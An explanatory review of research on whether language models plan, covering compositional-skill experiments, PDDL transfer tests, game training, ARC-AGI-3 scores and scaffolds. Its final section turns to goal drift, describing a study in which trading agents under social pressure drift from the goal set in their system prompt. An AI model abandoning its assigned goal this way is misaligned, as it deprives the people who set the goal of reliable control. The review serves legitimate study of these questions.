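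*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included inserting items into a list and deleting them. Reinforcement learning on single operations brought little or no improvement on mixed sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results had to be merged, the arrangement most like the evacuation. In a small test with software tools, models that had practised single tool calls also did poorly on requests that needed several.

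Their mathematical explanation starts by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. If single-step practice covers the situations in a ten-step task evenly, a 1% error rate per step means the whole task fails at most 10% of the time. That limit is higher if the task leads to situations that were rare during practice. If the task branches, several steps may be ready at once, which never happens in practice on single operations, so even perfect accuracy on those operations guarantees nothing about the whole task.

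Once a model learns to combine some skills, it can often combine more. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on functions that transform strings of text. They found that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to chain them, but training on simple chains did, and the model then solved longer chains than it had practised. It also got better at combining skills in a different task, provided it already knew that task's basic skills. Training it to predict the next word-piece on the same data had none of these effects. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar gain in larger models. After practice on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three rose from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 58% to 78%.

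Results in mathematics are more mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but mostly failed on problems that needed both. They succeeded only when the two skills were closely related and they had practised them enough.

The transfer that Yuan and colleagues found is the best evidence here for an ability to combine skills that isn't tied to one task. But it isn't yet evidence of planning, because the problem states which operations to perform and in what order in the string tasks and most of the list tasks. The model has to carry each result forward correctly, but it doesn't have to choose actions based on their expected results.

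In the puzzle Countdown, a player must choose how to combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) treats each solution as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and produce trees of unfamiliar shapes. But they persistently had more trouble with trees in which most of the calculation is on the right-hand side than with other trees of the same depth. This suggests that the models reuse smaller calculations, but that their success depends on how those calculations are arranged.

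### What the training builds

A model could improve at combined tasks by learning to plan or by learning which of its existing methods to use. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles in two ways, working forward from the start or backward from the result. At first the model picked between them at random. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles taught it to match the method to the type of puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50 to 60%. The researchers saw no new methods appear. The training had mainly taught the model to choose between the methods it already had, though the higher scores could easily have been mistaken for a new general ability.

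Training can also turn a sequence of steps into a single new skill. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a puzzle in which a model shortens a string by applying replacement rules. They limited the length of its answers so that it could not solve the hardest puzzles one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the puzzles in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step, and found that the model had started to merge several replacements into one. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model could replace "bae" with "a" directly.

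The reward checked only the format and the final answer, so the model could also have learned invalid shortcuts. Training it to copy successful answers did produce many such shortcuts, since an answer can be right despite a bad step. Reinforcement learning compared successes with failures on the same puzzle and discouraged steps that were more common in the failures. Merged steps appeared reliably only if the model's original training included runs of consecutive replacements, and the same number of scattered replacements didn't help.

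Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by having the language model Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, at four levels where the problems were too long to answer step by step, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before the training, it had rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. Its shortcuts also worked with new variable names, and on 7 of 9 circuits it correctly used a shortcut that the training had never required.

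This fits an accumulation of skills better than their integration, though it is more than making old answers more likely. A merged step is a larger skill that lets the model skip working through the smaller ones. A planner could use such shortcuts, as people do, but having more of them doesn't show that a planner is choosing among them.

Qu proposes a test that could help separate choosing steps from carrying them out. Researchers would give a model the first part of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes the rest. They would name the next operation in one version and give only the result so far in another. A model that succeeds only when told the next operation can carry out the steps but can't choose them.

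## Does training on some planning tasks improve planning on others?

In most experiments on combining skills, the problem lists the operations to perform, so a model can succeed without planning. A more direct approach is to train a model on some planning tasks and test it on others. Training a model to plan deliveries should also make it better at making timetables if a single planner handles both, but should help little if the two skills are separate.

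Controlled training is the cleanest way to test for this kind of transfer because researchers can compare the same model before and after training, on tasks they deliberately excluded. Outsiders rarely know which problems a commercial model practised on, so they usually can't tell whether it does well on an apparently new task because its training included something similar. Even in a controlled experiment, the starting model has already learned from a vast body of text, probably including planning puzzles. A lack of transfer is also ambiguous, because training on delivery problems, for example, may add delivery heuristics and leave an existing planner unchanged.

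### A common language for planning problems

Many of these experiments use the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. As Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, a planning task in PDDL has two parts. The domain sets out the rules of a small world: which actions exist, what must be true before each one (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). The problem lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A simplified delivery domain might have two actions:

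| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a truck from A to B | The truck is at A | The truck is at B and no longer at A |
| Load a parcel onto a truck at A | The truck and the parcel are both at A | The parcel is in the truck and no longer at A |

Suppose the truck is at the depot, the parcel is at a farm, and the goal is to have the truck at the depot with the parcel inside. The plan is to drive to the farm, load the parcel and drive back. A plan that starts with loading breaks the rules, because the truck and the parcel are in different places. A plan that sends the empty truck back and forth follows the rules but never reaches the goal. The program VAL checks for both kinds of failure, so researchers can score thousands of plans automatically.

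PDDL suits transfer experiments because every domain uses the same notation and the model receives the rules along with the problem. A general planner would therefore have all the information it needs, even in a domain that was not in its training data.

### High scores in familiar domains, zero in new ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to write PDDL plans. They generated 40,000 examples, 4,000 in each of ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and set aside a fifth to monitor training. Each example contained a domain, a problem and a valid plan from a conventional planning program. After three passes through the training examples, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains. It solved none of 500 problems from two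 other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

Most of the failed plans were like the truck going back and forth. They had correct grammar, used the right kinds of objects and broke relatively few preconditions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model could apply unfamiliar rules well enough to avoid most illegal moves, but it lacked a planner's ability to choose moves based on where they would lead.

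Belcamino and colleagues used a renaming control to find out what the model had learned in the ten familiar domains. The control replaces every meaningful name with an arbitrary label, so "move truck1 depot1 depot2" might become "a_0 o_7 o_2 o_5". The problem's structure stays the same, and a conventional planning program would solve it just as easily, but a model that relies on what it has learned about trucks and depots would lose the names it uses as clues.

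The researchers trained a second version of the model on renamed examples, introducing the labels gradually, and tested it on renamed problems. Its average score fell to 71.4%, which they take as evidence that names matter. But most of the drop came from a single domain, Maintenance, where the score fell from 98% to 0%. In the other nine, the average fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%, so in most domains a model can learn to solve the problems without relying on meaningful names. This isn't evidence of general planning, because renaming doesn't change a domain's structure. A model could recognise a transport problem from the number of actions and the objects each one takes, then apply a recipe that works only for transport.

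The researchers chose new labels for every problem, so the renaming removed the names' meaning and also kept the model from learning to associate each label with the same action across problems. Using the same arbitrary labels in every problem would separate these two effects. Giving renamed problems to the original model, which had trained on ordinary names, would show more directly how much it relied on those names.

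A third version of the model learned to write the same plans without step numbers, brackets or an end marker, and it averaged 72.2%. The loss was again uneven across domains. Blocksworld, which involves stacking blocks, fell from 90% to 4%, and a floor-painting domain fell from 100% to 73%, while the other eight domains rose slightly on average. The researchers trained each version only once, and the original model's Blocksworld score had swung from 96% to 50% and back to 90% between passes. The Blocksworld drop may therefore reflect unstable training as much as the change of format.

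Finally, Belcamino and colleagues tried reinforcement learning. The model wrote three plans for each problem, VAL checked them, and the reward depended on whether a plan worked rather than whether it matched the example. This raised the model's score in the ten domains from 51.9% to about 80% in half a pass through the problems, but its score on Rover and Briefcase was still zero. So imitating example plans was not the only obstacle to transfer. However, the model still practiced only in the same ten domains, where rewarding success can strengthen ten separate methods as easily as one general method.

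These results show that a model can solve more than 80% of new problems in familiar domains without having a planner that works elsewhere, but they don't rule out that such training could produce one. The model was tested on only two new domains, and these may have been hard, since it solved only 16% of problems even in Satellite, one of its training domains. All-or-nothing scoring would also hide any improvement that brought plans closer to the goal without reaching it. The training examples went straight from problem to plan, so the model had no practice in trying out alternatives before it answered. A larger model, more varied domains or written reasoning might change the result. The experiment provides little evidence about frontier models, which researchers have to test directly with renamed planning problems or new games such as ARC-AGI-3.

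*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models did poorly on PDDL problems that were larger than the training problems or had a different structure. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a model trained on seven domains had a success rate on four others that was within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate on the familiar ones. However, this model chooses which of 21 specialised agents to call, including agents that repair faulty plans, and doesn't write plans itself, so the skill that carried over was choosing agents.

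### Practice on games

Studies that train models on games report more transfer. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a small version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target and can get it permanently stuck. It trained another copy on a small version of Tetris. The table shows success rates (%) on some of the tests.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
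|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, practised size | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, single-square blocks | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld as a list of numbers | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Training on Sokoban tripled the model's score on Blocksworld problems shown as a grid, but an improvement in reading grids, rather than in planning, can account for most of the gain. The three Blocksworld tests contain the same 156 problems, and the score didn't rise when the problems were written in sentences. The model could already solve about 65% of them in that form, so its main difficulty with the grid was presumably reading it. Sokoban also presents each position as a grid of characters.

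The answer format is another confound. For every test in the table except school mathematics, the model had to write its thoughts between special tags before answering. Without this requirement, the untrained model's WebShop score rose from 7.0% to 37.9%, a larger gain than Sokoban training produced. The Sokoban-trained model scored 43.8% without the requirement, but with only 256 test problems, the difference between the two models could be chance. Sokoban training did produce larger gains on some other tests when the requirement was removed, raising scores from 34.0% to 44.9% on Blocksworld in sentences and from 1.6% to 34.4% on Tetris with single-square blocks.

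The improvement on Blocksworld problems written in sentences may still have been recovery, meaning that the training helped the model use an ability it already had. The untrained model could solve 65% of those problems when it wrote out its thoughts. Consistent with this, the survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning transfers well in mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, but hardly at all in abstract logic, which is rarer there.

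*lmgame-Bench* also reports that a copy of the model trained only on school mathematics improved little or not at all on Sokoban, Tetris and Blocksworld. So the gains didn't come from reinforcement learning in general. But the mathematics problems used a different answer format, so this copy didn't practise using the tags that had held the untrained model back.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *GlyphBench*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 games, including mazes, dungeon crawls and arcade games, and trained separate copies the same way on 100 mathematics problems and 100 coding problems. They then tested every version, including the untrained model, on 3,100 reasoning problems, with three attempts at each. Accuracy was 56.0% before training, 63.5% after games, 62.3% after mathematics and 59.0% after coding. Since mathematics training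 produced most of the same improvement without any games, only the remaining difference of about 1.2 points could be specific to games. The researchers also trained each version only once.

Much of the improvement could also have come from more answers finishing within the length limit of about 33,000 word-pieces. Before training, 22.6% of answers hit the limit. After training on games, only 6.5% did, and the average answer was about a third shorter. In other experiments, training makes answers longer, which can also raise scores on many kinds of problem by giving the model more room to work. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues lowered the limit to 2,000 or 8,000 word-pieces, the model trained on mathematics did best. Game training also did not clearly improve performance in competition mathematics or in fixing software.

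### Does planning transfer more than other skills?

If transfer comes from a shared planner, training that demands more planning should help more on other planning tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two models in each of five environments: an online shop, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. Averaged over the ten training runs, success rose by 46 points in the environment where the model trained and by 3.4 points in the others. Transfer within an environment was strong, with practice on easy shopping tasks raising the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

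The small gains in other environments don't rise with the amount of planning in the training task either. Answering questions with a search engine took at most five turns in training, while household tasks could take 30. Yet training on search raised scores in the other environments by an average of 5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the household tasks and 3.0 for the crafting game. Training in the grid world lowered the larger model's shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences in background knowledge and in how each environment presents information and accepts actions.

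Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found results more favourable to integration. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments at a time and repeated each experiment three times. Training on Sokoban transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than training in a simulated household did, even though the household is much more like the laboratory. A shared planner could explain this difference, which surface similarity can't.

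Liu and colleagues associate transfer with how difficult the planning is in the training environment and how much information each observation contains. These two factors are hard to separate with only four environments. The online shop required the least planning but still led to better transfer than the household, whose observations contained the least information. Adding irrelevant details to the training observations also improved transfer, although the tasks required the same planning. The model may have learned to pick out relevant information, which is useful in almost any environment. Scores in unfamiliar environments tended to fall as training went on, so "better transfer" can also mean a smaller loss.

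### Controls for a better experiment

A convincing experiment would include a second training run of equal length on tasks that need no planning. To be a fair control, it should match the planning run in answer format, number of turns, length limits and type of reward. The researchers would then test both models on unfamiliar planning tasks and on unfamiliar tasks of other kinds. The part of the transfer specific to planning would be:

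specific transfer = (P₁ − C₁) − (P₂ − C₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the scores on planning tasks and on other tasks after planning practice, and C₁ and C₂ are the same scores after control practice. Suppose a model scores 40% on both kinds of task before training. Planning practice raises its score to 52% on planning tasks and 46% on the others, while control practice raises both scores to 47%. The specific transfer is (52 − 47) − (46 − 47), or 6 percentage points, whereas comparing planning scores before and after planning practice would give 12.

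The unfamiliar planning tasks should also differ from the training tasks by degrees. For a model trained on truck deliveries, the tests might be:

- larger delivery problems
- delivery problems with arbitrary names
- delivery problems with a new kind of goal
- a different domain with a similar structure, such as an elevator that carries passengers
- a domain with different constraints, such as stacking blocks or a puzzle whose moves are irreversible

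If the model has learned recipes for deliveries, its scores should drop sharply on problems those recipes don't fit. A general planner's scores should drop much less, provided the problems at each distance from the training tasks are equally hard. Researchers could match difficulty by plan length or by the number of situations a conventional planning program has to consider.

Giving the planner a new kind of goal would be an easy way to test whether it is retargetable. Stein and colleagues note that goals in the standard problems for Logistics, a PDDL delivery domain, always specify where packages should be and never where vehicles should be. Researchers could therefore train a model on these problems and test it on one whose only goal is to have a truck at the airport. The actions and rules would all be familiar, but a procedure for delivering packages wouldn't help.

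Recovery of existing abilities needs a separate check, because it can also be specific to planning. Before training, the researchers could give the model many attempts at each test problem, in whichever format suits it best. If it solves most of them at least once, its score could rise after training because it uses those abilities more reliably.

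## What does success on an unfamiliar kind of task show?

In the controlled experiments, researchers chose what the model was trained on. Outsiders testing a finished commercial model can't do that, so they have to set tasks that are unlikely to have been in its training. They can disguise familiar planning problems or invent new games whose rules the model has to work out. The newest models do well on both, but it is hard to tell why.

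### Planning problems in disguise

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests language models on 360 new PDDL problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Its results now include a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Blocksworld problems involve up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench, a common earlier test, stopped at five blocks and 16 steps. Each model received the rules, the problem, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. The plan validator VAL checked every plan. Three conventional planning programs attempted the same problems, with 30 minutes per problem.

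The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, much as Belcamino and colleagues did with their small model. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
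| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

In early tests of this kind, disguising even small problems made language models fail almost completely, and several influential papers concluded that the models could not plan. GPT-4.1 still fits that description, but Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't.

If a model scores lower when the names in a problem are disguised, it was getting some help from them. But names could help a real planner too, since a person would find a delivery puzzle harder to follow if every truck and city were a string of random letters. Disguising the names can also make a model run out of space for its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. So a large drop in score is weak evidence that a model lacks a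 general planner.

A small drop in score shows that the model mostly doesn't need the names, but it may still recognise the structure. Corrêa and colleagues could check this because Gemini's reasoning is visible. Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Sokoban, a floor-painting domain and a transport domain) and never identified the other four. It solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the rest. If it had relied on recognising domains, its score should have held up better in the four it identified.

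This is good evidence that the model wasn't just recalling familiar domains, though it could apply a recipe without naming the domain. A difference of a few problems in one domain may also be chance, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more transport problems with the disguise than without it.

Recipes probably account for part of the success. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This works on any Blocksworld problem and takes little planning. The Spanner domain has a similar trick. A worker walks a one-way path to some loose nuts, and each spanner on the way can tighten only one nut, so the worker can pick up every spanner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems with ordinary names and 44 with disguised names, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16, while Scorpion Maidu solved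 31.

If the model already knew the Spanner trick, its success there shows only that it has accumulated another separate skill. If it worked the trick out from rules written in random strings, it must have considered what the actions lead to, which is much closer to what a general planner does. The scores don't show which happened, and the model could have known the trick because Spanner was a publicly available planning domain well before Gemini 3.1 Pro existed.

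### Games without instructions

Unlike PDDL problems, the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, do not state their rules or goals. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, each turn shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt states that the model is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

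The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. To keep the games distinct, the designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check makes it hard for a single method to work on many games.

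The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. So the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that most people can solve them all.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each level that it completes:

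level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human baseline comes from roughly the middle of the players who completed the level, and credit for beating it is capped. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. Suppose a model completes only the first three levels of a six-level game and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. It scores 25% on each of those levels, which together carry 6/21 of the weight, so its score for the game is about 7%.

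The same score can therefore result from very different performances. A model could score 30% by completing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as a human, or by matching people on fewer than a third of the games and failing the rest. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also notes that thinking does not lower the score, because only actions in the game count. This gives an advantage to a player that works out consequences before it moves, as a planner would.

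### From half a percent to 100%

The table gives the main results on the semi-private games in 2026. The scaffolds differ in how much of a model's earlier work they keep between turns.

| Month | Model | Score | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
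| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The March figure is from the April revision of the paper. The scores from Claude Sonnet 5.5 onwards are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above its standard score, so the later figures may also come from the more generous scaffold.

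Scores had stayed near zero for a while before the rise. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Many smaller or cheaper models still score near zero. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November, although it scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%. So two models can be about equally good at grid puzzles with worked examples but differ greatly when they have to explore.

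Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clearer example. It solved more planning problems than the best conventional program when given the rules and the goal in writing, but its preview version scored only 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 at release. Its planning ability may not extend to these games. Or it may be able to plan well in them once it knows the rules, but failed because it couldn't discover the rules or remember them from one turn to the next. Results from different scaffolds suggest that memory was a large part of the problem.

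### Where does the planning take place?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. After each action, the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning between turns and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is plausible and anyone can rerun the public games.

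The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of set-up. It says its Standard scaffold lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features the model's developer designed for it.

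ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's scores on the Standard scaffold and with the Provider Adapter at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard scaffold and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than it did on the Standard scaffold at maximum effort.

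TNW's title is stronger than these results justify. Nothing in the adapter's description suggests that it contains game rules, chooses goals or compares possible moves. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning and manages the history. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. Astra's score therefore required both a strong model and a scaffold that preserved its reasoning.

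The notes that Astra kept on the Standard scaffold show more clearly how the work was divided. In one game with coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote down a plan that amounts to "extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to 2, then shorten mechanism 8 to 1". The model composed the plan, and the scaffold stored it while the model carried it out. A model can therefore plan across more than one turn but still depend on the scaffold's memory to do so.

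Researchers could test this dependence by editing the notes during a game. If they deleted the plan but left the rules, and the model quickly produced an equally good plan, the notes would mainly be saving it effort. If the model could no longer find a plan, it would have been relying on work it couldn't easily repeat. ARC Prize reports results only for retained reasoning and compaction together, so they don't show which mattered more.

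Scaffolds can also contribute strategies. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes scaffolds that researchers built with three public games in mind, then tried on others. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it stayed at 0.0% on another. Some of the thinking came from the people who designed the scaffold, and it suited only certain games. The 97.1% score also shows that the model could read the grid well enough to play that game. This partly answers the claim in the subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception, not planning, governs performance on the benchmark.

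### Other routes to a high score

A model that succeeds on a seemingly unfamiliar task may have practised on something very similar. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on earlier ARC puzzles, which represent colours as numbers, the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, even though the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark's name. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included plenty of ARC data. It also describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times.

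Developers could do the same with games. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones, but all of them use the same grid, similar controls and the same progression of levels. Practice on thousands of imitations would teach a model how to explore such a game and which goals to consider first. Astra at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Excellent planning could explain that, but so could experience with similar games, since the human players were seeing this kind of game for the first time.

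The public games are even less reliable as a test. To show this, the foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves. The foundation never puts scores from public games on its official leaderboard. But independent researchers often have to use these games, because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), for example, uses the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total, to test an agent that learns an environment by writing programs.

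That agent also illustrates another confound. A model that can write and run code may build a conventional solver to do the planning. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one program for each of 13 PDDL domains, which takes any problem from that domain and returns a plan. The model also had to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that each program would always succeed on problems meeting the stated conditions. It managed this in 12 of the 13 domains. Earlier Python programs had solved every test problem in 14 domains.

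A program of this kind might do no planning when it runs. For Spanner, it can follow a fixed rule to pick up every spanner. For a harder domain, it might use a standard algorithm to search thousands of positions. Either way, the model could score 100% in a dozen domains just by being very good at programming. The system as a whole would then plan for many goals, even though the network might only translate each problem into code.

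ARC-AGI-3 players use the same approach when they can. Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game when the foundation gave it a place to run code. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). The foundation gives models no tools in the official tests, but it can't see whether a company's system uses its own tools behind the interface. Nothing suggests that Astra's system did.

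A system can also succeed by making many attempts instead of planning. The best AI system in an earlier preview of ARC-AGI-3 was StochasticGoose, which learned by trial and error and was not a language model. It scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That is far more than any frontier model scored on the full benchmark at release, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because the preview used different games.

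Random play can get through the easiest levels too. In the first level of one public game, it wins one time in 355, so about 246 attempts would give it an even chance of at least one win. The designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. At that rate, an even chance would take about 6,900 attempts. Such persistence adds almost nothing to the score because efficiency is squared, and the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions on a level. But the scoring doesn't prevent a company from running a model many times and publishing the best run. Choosing the best run could hardly matter for Astra, because all six of its Provider Adapter scores were above 96%.

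### Making success more telling

The simplest improvement is to write new families of problems after a model's training has ended. New examples from an old family are much less useful because a model may recognise the family, as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban under random names. The families should also differ in structure. All the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so a model could learn a general method for such games and still fail to timetable a building project. Success on new games, timetables and supply problems in the same month would be harder to explain by targeted practice.

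Comparisons between models also need a fixed scaffold. Many news reports, including one from TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different scaffolds. On the Standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a remarkable improvement for models released about two months apart, and a change of scaffold can't explain it.

A newer model may complete more levels of an unfamiliar game because it has become better at discovering rules, rather than better at planning. Researchers could check by giving the older and newer models an equally unfamiliar task that needs no planning, such as watching a recording of someone playing a new game and predicting what the next action will do. Suppose the older model predicts 40% of these outcomes correctly and completes 10% of levels, while the newer one predicts 80% and completes 60%. Better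 understanding of the games might explain the whole improvement. If both models predicted 80% and only the completion rate rose, better planning would be a much more likely cause.

Understanding the games may have been the main obstacle. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. The finding suggests that the models could already plan reasonably well in such games before they could discover the rules.

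Changing the goal would test this more directly. After a model has completed a game, researchers could ask it to reach some other position, such as one with the player in the opposite corner and every door closed. The rules would stay the same, but habits about how such games are usually won would help little. A conventional program could find the shortest solution for comparison. The model would also need practice with ordinary goals stated in words, so that misreading the instruction could not explain a failure.

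## Does the system keep to its goal when something pulls it away?

A system that plans is more likely to keep to its goal after a distraction, as long as the distraction doesn't change the goal. If the goal is to get a parcel to a farm by van, a planner can deal with a phone call and a closed road, then compare the van's position with the goal and find a new route. A chain of learned responses has no goal to return to, and each response depends on whatever came just before it, so an interruption can set off a different chain.

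Researchers study this by measuring goal drift, which is how far an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal over a long task. Drift differs from low goal-directedness, in which a system works towards the right goal without using its full ability, and from error-incoherence, which concerns variation between repeated attempts.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, placed four language models in a simulated stock market. Each model managed the portfolio of a fictional firm, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the model received news and prices, then bought or sold shares. Some shares suited low emissions and the rest suited high profits, so its purchases showed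 which goal it was following.

The researchers then pushed the agent towards the other goal. It received articles about rival funds doing better, emails from unhappy stakeholders and staff, and technical questions on unrelated subjects. Once it began to drift, it also received articles praising the new strategy. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

The main measure compares the agent with itself in a run without pressure:

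drift = aligned share without pressure − aligned share under pressure

The aligned share is the fraction of the available money invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal. If it falls from 80% to 60%, drift is 0.2. A rise counts as zero drift.

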